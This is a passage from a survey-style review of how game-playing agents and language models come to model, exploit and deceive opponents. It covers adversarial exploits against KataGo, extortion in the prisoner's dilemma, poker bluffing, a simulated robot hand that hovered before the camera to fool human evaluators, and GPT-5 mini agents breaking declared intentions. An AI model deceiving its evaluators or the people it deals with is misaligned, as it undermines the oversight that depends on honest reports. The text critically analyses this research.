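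The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined the board 4,096 times per move, and a stronger version of the adversary could still win when KataGo did so ten million times. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is, and the adversary captures it. One of Wang's co-authors learned to do this and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

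The adversary wasn't a strong player in general. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes its strategy as weak and degenerate, and people can easily learn to defend against it. But it had the advantage of training against one fixed victim, and when planning a move, it could use the victim's own network to predict how the victim would reply. In effect, its designers gave it a nearly perfect opponent model. So a player can be much better at a game than its opponent and still be exploited, and an exploiter with enough access to its target needs little general skill.

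Repairs have reduced this weakness but not removed it. KataGo's developer added training games that start from positions typical of the attack, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries. One beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo examined the board 512 times per move. It used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. Another used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 network, the newest they tested, in 56% of games when KataGo examined the board 65,536 times per move.

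Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. With a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat the attackers it had already faced. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the last defender, won 81% of games against it. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. They suspect self-play causes it, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves the same way gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge.

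KataGo misjudged the board, and knowing more about its opponent's beliefs or goals wouldn't obviously have corrected the mistake. As in the kitchens, an unfamiliar player mainly created situations that had never come up in play between copies of the same agent.

### Working out an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma

A cleaner test would use a game with so few situations to master that only the opponent is worth learning about. The iterated prisoner's dilemma comes close. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Weis and colleagues used, both players get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. In any single round, a player therefore scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating.

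Repeating the game changes this, because a player's choice in one round can affect what the other player does in later rounds. Suppose one opponent cooperates at first and then copies the player's previous move, while another tosses a coin every round. Over 100 rounds, always cooperating earns 100 points against the copier, and always defecting earns 2. Against the coin-tosser, always defecting earns about 100 and always cooperating earns about 0. A player who can't tell in advance which opponent it faces does best to find out early.

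Weis and colleagues trained agents with memory on games of 100 rounds. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent. The rest were against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents got no label identifying their opponent.

They used two learning algorithms. The first trains a network to predict the whole course of the game, including the opponent's moves, and then uses those predictions to try out possible continuations 15 rounds ahead. They first trained this network on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. The second is a standard actor-critic method, in which the network learns to choose moves and estimate future reward but isn't trained to predict the opponent. Because the first algorithm explicitly trains a model of the opponent,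 only the second tests whether reward alone is enough to produce one.

Agents of both kinds came to cooperate with other learners. To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages.

The agents first trained only against fixed strategies. During a game, they worked out which strategy they were facing and moved toward the best response, with no change to their weights. The actor-critic agents did this too, so a simple reward was enough to teach them to adapt to an opponent they hadn't met.

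In the next stage, the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one to play against it. The new agent learned to exploit that adaptability through extortion. An extorter makes cooperation the other player's best option while keeping most of the benefit. Suppose it cooperates 70% of the time after the other player has cooperated and never after the other has defected. A player who always cooperates then averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points per round, more than the 0 it would get by always defecting. The extorter averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. In the experiment, the actor-critic extorter averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point it would get from steady mutual cooperation.

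In the last stage, two extorters trained against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then across games as training reinforced what had worked. The agents trained to predict ended up cooperating. The actor-critic agents moved toward cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. Plain actor-critic training did reach cooperation in the full mixture of opponents, so it was unstable only in this staged version.

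Two further comparisons support the explanation. Agents that trained only with another learner, without the varied fixed strategies, ended up defecting. So did agents that were told at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a particular fixed strategy. An agent given this information doesn't need to infer what its opponent is from the play, so other agents can't exploit that inference.

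The finding is grade 1 because the opponent's strategy is a type. Each fixed strategy depends only on the previous round, so an agent could identify it just by tracking how the opponent has responded to each result. Weis and colleagues didn't probe the hidden state to see whether the agents stored anything richer. The reward is also simple but not sparse, since agents receive points after most rounds.

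Extortion is a clear case of an agent learning from a simple reward to steer another agent's choices to its own advantage. It isn't necessarily deception, because it needn't involve a false belief. It also doesn't prove that the extorter models how its victim adapts, because the extorter trained against a single frozen opponent and could have learned a fixed routine that happened to work.

### When designers supply the opponent model

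Plain agents had much more trouble with a sparser game. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), two agents raced for food on a foggy 11 × 11 grid. An agent got 1 point for reaching food, half a point if both arrived together, and nothing otherwise. It could see 2 squares in thick fog and 5 in thin fog, so it often had to guess where its opponent was heading.

The experiment compared a plain agent with one that had a built-in opponent model, a network that turned up to 50 past observations into a map of the opponent's likely destinations. After each training game, the program corrected the map using the food the opponent had gone on to reach. Both agents learned to estimate the future reward of each move while training against a scripted opponent that headed for the nearest food.

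The plain agent often failed to learn properly when each update carried reward information back only one move. On a map with scattered food and thin fog, all three of its training runs ended with 37% to 46% of a fair share (half of the food). The agent with the opponent model never failed this way. When updates reached back three moves, the plain agent also trained well, earning 77% to 88% of a fair share on that map, compared with 95% or more for the agent with the opponent model.

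Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the map of destinations after training, to see whether the agent still relied on it. When both agents had trained well, this eliminated the advantage in five of six comparisons. Against the familiar opponent in thick fog, a lead of 0.64 pieces of food became a deficit of 0.47. When the plain agent had trained badly, much of the lead remained, falling in one case from 1.50 to 0.84. So the opponent model gave the agent useful information during play and also made training more stable.

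The comparison doesn't show that knowledge of the opponent caused the stability. The plain agent had no access to the past observations that fed the opponent model, so any useful summary of the past might have helped. Blanking the map also gave the agent an input it had never seen in training, which could by itself disrupt its play. Each condition had only three training runs, and some of the differences between conditions are small compared with the variation between runs.

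The advantage shrank or nearly vanished in some conditions. On a map with plenty of food close together, losing one piece mattered little because another was nearby, and once the plain agent trained well, it did almost as well as the agent with the opponent model. The opponent model also added almost nothing for well-trained agents facing an opponent that followed them around to deny them food. That opponent's goal depended on the agent's own movements, which the agent already knew about. On the map with scattered food, the lead in thin fog fell from 0.96 to 0.04 when both agents had a running estimate of where everything was, but a lead of 0.60 remained in thick fog.

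In preliminary runs where the opponent model started untrained, its early guesses were noise, and the rest of the network learned not to use them. The network rarely went back to using the guesses, even as they improved, so Petran and Edelkamp had to train the opponent model beforehand on games between scripted players. An agent that has to build its own model from reward may face a similar problem, since a guess about an opponent brings no reward until it is good enough to act on.

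### Diversity, hidden information and difficulty

As the probes of partner speed suggested, varied partners give an agent a reason to tell them apart only if their differences call for different actions. For example, cooks who walk round a counter in different directions add variety, but they don't teach an agent to notice that nobody is fetching onions. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each training population differed in their choices in the same situations, with zero meaning identical behaviour. Their own population scored 0.30, and those of three rival methods scored 0.31, 0.34 and 0.43. The method with the highest score was not the one that worked best with people.

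How much an agent gains by inferring something about another depends on what information is hidden. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked the map of destinations, their well-trained agents got 1.10 fewer pieces of food in thick fog and 0.48 fewer in thin fog against the familiar opponent. But agents can't always get the information they need. In Gessler and colleagues' kitchens, the second cook needed to know the recipe, but self-play taught pairs a code that worked only between copies of the same agent.

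Whether an agent learns a useful model of others then depends on how hard that model is to learn. Learning was easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent could see every move its opponent made and earned points quickly. In the foraging game, fog kept agents from seeing every move, and points came more slowly. A richer model of others may be just as valuable when rewards are sparse as when they are frequent, but an agent is less likely to learn one without help, such as a prediction task, earlier training or partners whose differences show early in the game.

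## Bluffing and deception without a model of the one deceived

An agent that has learned nothing about a particular opponent can still deceive it. Poker is the clearest case. If a player bets only with good cards, opponents soon stop calling, so a sound strategy must include some bets with bad cards. In a small enough version of the game, we can calculate exactly how often to make them.

### Kuhn poker

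In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough for him to solve completely. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each of two players antes one chip and draws a card. The first player then bets another chip or passes. After a bet, the second player must call, by adding a chip, or fold and lose the ante. After a pass, the second player can pass or bet, and the first player must call or fold if there is a bet. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other if there was no bet, or two if there was.

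A player should never call with a 1, which can't win, or fold a 3, which can't lose. Betting with a 2 is pointless, because an opponent with a 1 will fold and an opponent with a 3 will call. The harder decisions are how often to bluff by betting with a 1, how often to call with a 2 (which beats only a bluff), and how often the first player should bet with a 3 instead of hiding it by passing.

Kuhn found that the second player has exactly one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has infinitely many, one for each rate g between 0 and 1 at which that player might bet with a 3.

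| Player and situation | Choice | Equilibrium rate |
|---|---|---|
| First player, holding 3 | Bet | g |
| First player, holding 1 | Bet (a bluff) | g/3 |
| First player, holding 2, after passing and facing a bet | Call | 1/3 + g/3 |
| Second player, holding 1, after a pass | Bet (a bluff) | 1/3 |
| Second player, holding 2, facing a bet | Call | 1/3 |

The first player therefore bets the lowest card a third as often as the highest. To see why, suppose the second player holds the 2 and faces a bet. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a 1 and loses two against a 3. The first player is equally likely to hold either card but bets the 3 three times as often, so a quarter of these bets are bluffs. Calling earns an average of

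¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1,

which is the same as folding. The second player can't gain by calling more or less often.

The second player could exploit any other ratio. If the first player bluffed half as often as they bet the 3, a third of the bets would be bluffs. Calling with the 2 would then lose two thirds of a chip on average, less than folding would, so the second player should always call and the bluffs would fail. If the first player never bluffed, the second player should always fold the 2, and betting the 3 would earn less.

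The second player's calling rate likewise makes bluffing no better or worse than passing for a first player who holds the 1. Passing always loses one chip. Bluffing loses two chips against a 3. Against a 2, it wins one chip two thirds of the time, when the second player folds, and loses two chips the rest of the time, which averages zero. The 2 and the 3 are equally likely, so bluffing also loses one chip on average.

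The value of the game is easiest to calculate with g = 0, where the first player always opens with a pass and calls a third of the time when holding a 2.

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens after the first pass | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The second player passes | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | The second player bets and the first folds | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | The second player passes (+1) two thirds of the time and otherwise bluffs (0 on average) | +2/3 |
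| 2 | 3 | The second player bets, and the first folds (−1) two thirds of the time and otherwise calls (−2) | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | The second player passes (+1) two thirds of the time and otherwise bluffs, and the first calls (+2) | +4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | The second player passes | +1 |

The six results add up to −1/3. Since the deals are equally likely, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, whatever the value of g. Kuhn suggests that this disadvantage comes from having to act first.

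With g = 0 the first player never bluffs, but the second player still has to. If the second player stopped bluffing and changed nothing else, the first player could fold the 2 to every bet, bet every 3, and win 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18.

This arithmetic depends on the stakes, as Kuhn showed by varying the size of the bet, but not on the opponent's habits or beliefs. If the ante is a and the bet is b, the second player should bluff at a rate of b/(2a + b), as long as the bet is less than twice the ante. A bet of half the ante gives a rate of one in five. When the bet reaches twice the ante, there is a solution in which neither player bluffs.

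A player who folds a 2 to a bluff has given up a winning hand, so an equilibrium bluff counts as deception if we judge deception by its effect. The bluff would still work if the bluffer published the strategy beforehand, because the opponent would know that a quarter of the bets were bluffs but not which ones.

### Programs that play close to equilibrium

Full-size poker is too big to solve exactly, so the strongest programs approximate an equilibrium. Libratus beat four professionals at two-player Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at tables of six in 2019. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that programs of this kind act on the current hand's cards and bets and ignore what earlier hands revealed about the opponent.

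Overnight, Libratus calculated better replies to bet sizes that its professional opponents had often used, but this filled gaps in its own approximation of the equilibrium and did not target any player's weaknesses. Pluribus played at tables of six, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so only actual games could show that its approach worked.

Both programs used versions of counterfactual regret minimisation. The algorithm plays against itself many times. For each decision, it keeps a running total of how much more each alternative would have earned, and it chooses alternatives with larger totals more often. In two-player zero-sum games, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

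Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, compared this algorithm with a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the future payoff of each action. Leduc hold'em is a small form of poker in which each player has one private card, and one shared card appears between two rounds of betting. The two programs trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000. Both bluffed, although no part of the reward was specifically for bluffing. The equilibrium algorithm bluffed more often, but the success rates were similar. Its opponent folded to 36% of its bluffs, and the Q-network's opponent folded to 34%. Under a second, stricter definition, the figures were 37% and 39%.

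Some of those bluffs may have been ordinary bets, because the first definition counted any raise with an unpaired card below a ten. Začiragić and colleagues used a full deck of 52 cards, in which a nine outranks at least 28 of the other 51, so a player who raises with a nine before the shared card appears will often be ahead. The equilibrium algorithm "bluffed" most often with sevens, eights and nines. The two programs also trained only against each other, so each may have adapted to the other's folding habits. In addition, the equilibrium algorithm had not converged.

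Stratego gives more striking examples. Each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the low-ranked Spy captures it if the Spy attacks first.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained entirely by self-play. Ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without settling in games like Stratego, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash's training therefore adjusts the reward to discourage each player from straying far from a reference strategy, which makes play settle. The settled strategy becomes the next reference, and repeating the process moves play towards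 an equilibrium.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on an online platform. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that made it look weak, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it. These examples were selected, so they show that DeepNash's bluffs sometimes worked but not how often.

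Perolat and colleagues built no explicit opponent model into DeepNash, so no component calculates how likely each arrangement of the opponent's pieces is. The network could still have learned such information, and testing for it would take probes like those in the Overcooked experiments. The designers also gave the network an input that lists the ranks still possible for every piece on the board, including DeepNash's own, given what both players have seen. For DeepNash's own pieces, this is close to a record of what an attentive opponent could know. A network can learn to move an unrevealed Scout boldly when that record still allows the piece to be a 10, without working out the opponent's beliefs for itself.

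A later program, Ataraxos, does predict hidden pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate network trained for this on games Ataraxos played against itself. The network estimates what a copy of Ataraxos would probably be hiding if it had made the moves seen so far. Before it moves, Ataraxos plays out its options against several of these guesses. It therefore represents its opponent's hidden pieces, but not how that opponent differs from Ataraxos.

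Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Sokota and colleagues told him that the program would not adapt to his play, and they left time between games for him to study it and prepare. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Twenty games are a much weaker test than the training runs that produced KataGo's adversaries, so Ataraxos could still have an unknown weakness.

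DeepNash's training adjusted its reward, and Libratus calculated its strategy instead of learning from rewards in the usual way. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the online strategy game with a reward closer to purely sparse and simple: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Players see only the squares near their own territory, and they win by capturing the opponent's base. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

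At first, this reward was too sparse to learn from, because an agent moving at random almost never captured a distant base. Straka and colleagues therefore started training with the bases two to six squares apart and gradually moved them further away. They list feints among the game's tactics, such as threatening one flank while attacking elsewhere, but they do not measure how often the agent uses them. The agent also sees a running record of the opponent's total army and land, which can indicate whether the opponent is expanding or saving up for an attack. The agent's success therefore shows that a sparse reward can be enough to learn a game that rewards deception, but it is weaker evidence than Kuhn's solution that deception needs no information about the opponent.

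### Misleading signals from very simple agents

Much simpler systems can mislead others too. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved small robots that searched an arena for food and avoided poison. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. A small neural network with no memory connected each robot's sensors to its wheels and light. The robots that scored best passed on their network settings, with random changes, to the next generation.

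When the robots in a group were closely related, or the researchers selected whole groups by their combined score, the robots evolved signals that helped others find food. When the robots were unrelated and the researchers selected them individually, many evolved to shine their lights away from the food. Other robots still tended to approach the lights, so the signals drew them to the wrong place.

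In early generations, the robots switched their blue lights on and off at random. Robots that found food stayed there, so there was more light near the food, and later generations came to approach blue light because it helped them find food. Shining a light while feeding then became a disadvantage, because it attracted competitors.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, followed this second stage. Robots evolved to give off less light near food but never stopped completely. As the light became a poorer guide to food, hiding it brought less benefit, and random changes preserved some of the old signalling. Withholding a signal is a borderline case of deception because it may leave others ignorant without misleading them. The lights that drew robots away from food in the 2007 experiment are a better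 example of deception.

The robots had nowhere to store a model of a particular competitor. Their behaviour was effective because other robots approach blue light, and that information was implicit in which robots had scored well over many generations. Reinforcement learning can shape behaviour in the same way within a single agent's training.

Agents can also mislead people. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human judgements. Evaluators watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. In one task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that evaluators thought the hand had grasped it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier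 to judge.

This is a real version of the earlier example in which a person in a chair awards points for reaching a plate. Here too, a fixed habit would have been enough to earn the reward. To test whether the agent had learned more, a researcher could let it see where the camera was, then move the camera and check whether the hand shifted to block the new line of sight. Language models can also mislead human raters with text, but they start with far more information about people than the robot hand had.

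### What knowing the victim adds

Equilibrium play gains nothing from many of an opponent's mistakes. Murgoci and colleagues calculated how much one equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker earns against several flawed players, and how much the best response to each player would earn. The results are in chips per hand, averaged over playing first and second.

| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
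|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Bets and calls only with a 3 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Bluffs with every 1 and calls with every 2 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The equilibrium strategy is safe because it makes opponents indifferent between bluffing and passing with a 1, and between calling and folding with a 2. For the same reason, it gains nothing when the last two players always do one or the other. A player who knew about these mistakes could profit by bluffing often against the cautious player and folding the 2 to any bet. The opposite works against the reckless player, so a player who wants the extra quarter of a chip has to tell the two apart.

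AlphaExploitem, a program by Murgoci and colleagues, does this by reading a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against past versions of itself and a set of scripted players with typical human faults. In Leduc hold'em, it earned an average of 1.16 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per hand from flawed players it had not faced in training, compared with 0.53 for an equilibrium strategy. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.52.

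Hiding the record could have disrupted the network's play in other ways, as blanking the map of destinations could have in the foraging game. Even so, the program earned more than twice as much from unfamiliar opponents as the equilibrium strategy did, which is good evidence that it used what it had seen of them. This is grade 1 because the scripted players were types that almost never changed.

Opponents that learn offer another opportunity, because a player can shape what they expect. A pool hustler loses a few cheap games on purpose, waits for the stakes to rise and then plays properly. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, measure what such tactics are worth. Their comparison is with a player who announces a fixed strategy, which may be random, and sticks to it. Over T rounds against a given learner,

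deception bonus = (highest total payoff from any sequence of actions) − T × (payoff per round of the best announced strategy).

Ahmadi and colleagues call behaviour deceptive only if it misleads someone about how the agent will behave in future. They treat randomness as mere unpredictability, so Kuhn's bluffs don't count as deceptive. Their definition is narrower than one based on effects alone, but it distinguishes this kind of deception from equilibrium bluffing.

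One of their games can be retold with a hidden coin. In each round, a hider puts the coin in the left or right hand, and a guesser names a hand. Whoever wins the round takes a point from the other. The guesser can also sit out for a tiny, certain gain. This guesser picks left in the first round, then always chooses whatever would have scored best against all the hider's past choices.

If the hider announces a fifty-fifty mix, the guesser sits out and the hider earns nothing. No other announced mix does better. But suppose the hider alternates between right and left, starting with right. The guesser first guesses left, so the hider wins a point. Having seen only right, the guesser then guesses right, and the hider wins again with left. The record is now balanced, so the guesser sits out the third round, in which the hider chooses right. The record then has more rights than lefts, so the guesser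 guesses right and the hider wins the fourth round with left. From then on, the hider wins a point every second round. After 100 rounds it has 51 points, all of them deception bonus.

The bonus depends heavily on the game. It is zero if one action is always best for the learner, because nothing the other player does changes the learner's choice. In other games, it can be arbitrarily large. Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games, with 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where both players could gain together, and in zero-sum games it grew with the number of available actions.

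Finding the best deception can be very hard. In one game where the deceiver has only five actions, the learner must observe at least 12,900 carefully balanced choices before it makes the one mistake that benefits the deceiver. In general, even approximating the best payoff against this kind of learner is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games.

These calculations assume that the deceiver knows how the victim learns, but an agent could discover a fixed routine such as "right, left, right, left" by trial and error against a single guesser, just as the extorter in the prisoner's dilemma could have done against its frozen opponent. Varied victims are harder to deceive this way. Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm for an opponent whose learning rule is unknown but comes from a known list. It tries the best routine for each possible rule, tracks how well each one does, and eventually earns at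 least about half of the best possible payoff. This works only under extra assumptions, including that the opponent has a limited memory and that the deceiver has a neutral action that can clear it.

Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022, has an explicit model of other players. It plays Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Nothing enforces their promises. Cicero predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversation, plans its own moves in response, and writes messages that fit the plan. Its designers built in this process and trained it partly on records of human games, so its model of other players did not emerge from reward. In 40 online games with people, it scored more than twice the human average.

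Cicero predicted people well but was not especially good at influencing them. Wongkamjan and colleagues (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and compared what the players wrote with what they did. Cicero usually outplayed the people, but the researchers attribute this to its strategy and found Cicero weak at both deception and persuasion. A player can use an accurate prediction of someone's next move to position its armies without changing that person's mind.

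### When declarations and actions don't match

Comparing only Cicero's promises with its moves can overcount its lies. Cicero writes messages to fit its current plan, but it may revise the plan before the moves are due. It can therefore send a promise that matches its plan and break that promise a few minutes later.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* Twenty agents, all running the language model GPT-5 mini, managed industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource. Each could tell its neighbours whom it would attack on the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. The researchers counted a lie whenever an agent's next action differed from what it had declared. The rate was 44% when the instructions did not give agents permission to lie, and 65% when they did. The researchers conclude that deception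 emerged spontaneously, but they don't report telling the first group not to lie.

Many of these mismatches could have occurred without any intent to deceive. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military strength than the target, and a target can rearm between the declaration and the attack. Calling off the attack would then be sensible, but it would count as a bluff. Attacking a neighbour that had since become weaker would count as a "diversion". Agents had about five neighbours on average, so an agent that chose both its declaration and its action at random from six options would also mismatch about 83% of the time.

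The types of mismatch also give some reason for doubt. The clearest lie would be to promise peace and then attack, and agents did this in at most about 2% of declarations. Nearly all the other mismatches were threats that agents didn't carry out or carried out against someone else.

Diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations when agents were given permission to lie, which is harder to explain by changes of plan alone. Some agents may have started to mislead others on purpose, but the instruction could also have made them less careful about keeping their declarations consistent. Either way, the increase doesn't show how much of the original 44% was deliberate.

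A better experiment would have each agent privately record its plan when it makes a declaration. A declaration that contradicted the recorded plan would be much stronger evidence of lying than one the agent later failed to follow. Researchers could also freeze the game between declaration and action, so that no agent had a new reason to change its mind. To test whether false declarations worked as deception, they would need to measure whether neighbours responded to them, for example by defending against an attack that never came, and whether the declaring agent gained as a result.

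## Whether narrow training gives language models social reasoning

Before a language model receives any reward, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Keeping track of what a character in a novel wants and knows helps it predict what that character will say next. Narrow training might therefore add social ability, make an existing ability more reliable, or weaken it.

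Comparing a model before and after training can show which of these happened, but many experiments involve no training. Researchers give an already trained model instructions and observe its behavior, which shows what the model can do but not where the ability came from.

### Predicting others and acting on the prediction

Most tests of theory of mind in language models are based on the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back, and the correct answer is the basket. Second-order questions are about a belief about a belief, such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is. Some tests go up to the fourth order.

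A correct answer to this question is weak evidence of social reasoning, because the story and its solution appear often in the text that models learn from. A model that reliably predicts other agents may still not use its predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to them "functional theory of mind". They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which here is the reward per round that a player loses by not playing the best response.

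Language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, playing paper earns 1 point per round. Choosing evenly among the three moves earns 0 on average, a regret of 1 point per round.

Llama 2 70B correctly predicted its opponent's next move 96.8% of the time when asked in a separate prompt. A player that acted on those predictions would have had a regret of about 0.05 per round. The model's actual regret was 0.97, almost as bad as random play. Mixtral, another open model, predicted just as well and had a regret of 0.54, while a simple program that learned from past rounds had a regret of 0.08.

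If a model of another agent has to affect how a system acts, Llama 2 barely had one while it was playing. The experiment shows that a language model can predict an opponent's moves without using those predictions to choose its own. The language models tested date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show that current models would fail at rock-paper-scissors.

### Training on mathematics and code

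Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward if the answer is correct. Developers have used this method, largely on mathematics and code, to produce "reasoning models", which write out long reasoning before they answer.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models are also better at social reasoning by comparing nine models on three benchmarks. HiToM uses computer-generated stories about people moving objects, with questions up to the fourth order. ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the pairs, with the non-reasoning model or setting first.

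| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |

Reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt slightly on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. Longer reasoning also seemed to lower scores on HiToM. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when Gong and colleagues cut off its reasoning after 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and made it answer. They conclude that prolonged thinking is harmful on complex social questions.

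The limit on reply length may explain this result more simply. Wherever they could, the researchers limited replies to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. If many of those replies were cut off before reaching an answer, they would have counted as wrong, and forcing the model to answer sooner would have helped. Counting the unfinished replies would show whether this happened.

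The multiple-choice format was also a problem. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning did much better on HiToM when the researchers removed the answer options. Their written reasoning suggested that, with the options present, they had been picking the most plausible one instead of working through the story.

None of these pairs isolates the effect of training on mathematics. Turning reasoning off in Qwen3 changes how the model answers, but doesn't remove the training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were trained differently, but the differences go beyond mathematics and code.

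*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports a similar comparison with Claude. Claude got full marks on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories with thinking on or off. On questions about a longer story with nested beliefs and intentions, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

The gap was wider on 14 questions that alter familiar stories. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on a label and then reads it. The question is what Jake believes is in the box. Without thinking, Claude answered shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys, because Jake had packed the box himself. Across the 14 questions, Claude averaged 71% with thinking and 50% without, counting partial credit. In both settings it scored zero on the same four questions, which de Haan and colleagues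 believe require picturing the scene.

They conclude that reasoning makes a model more likely to find an answer it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new kind of social ability. They cite similar findings about RLVR in general. Claude's second answer about the shoe box supports this conclusion, although "Why?" may have worked as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Here too, switching off the thinking did not undo the training.

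#### Decrypto

Both of these studies mostly asked questions about finished stories. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) used a word game in which players' knowledge keeps changing. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for the keyword at each of those positions, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve both hear the hints and try to work out the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. All three then see the correct code, so Eve gradually learns what sort of hint goes with each number.

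Alice's hints have to be clear to Bob and obscure to Eve. To test whether models could take Eve's perspective, the researchers had the model playing Alice predict Eve's guess. Eve was right on about 52% of turns. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted that she would be right nearly every time, even on the first turn, when she had no earlier hints and 24 possible codes to choose from. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. Only the predictions of Llama 3.1-70B, an older model without reasoning training, reflected that Eve would have to guess.

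However, Llama was less accurate than the others at predicting Eve's actual guesses. This comparison overstates the others' ability, because a model that always predicts that Eve will find the code will be right about half the time without taking her into account.

The reasoning models also played better. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played as Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They replayed the games with different language models as Eve or Bob. As Eve, DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 codes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet intercepted 14, and Llama intercepted about 8. Playing as Bob with the human hints, Claude won 17% of games and Llama won 3%, while the original human partners won 40%.

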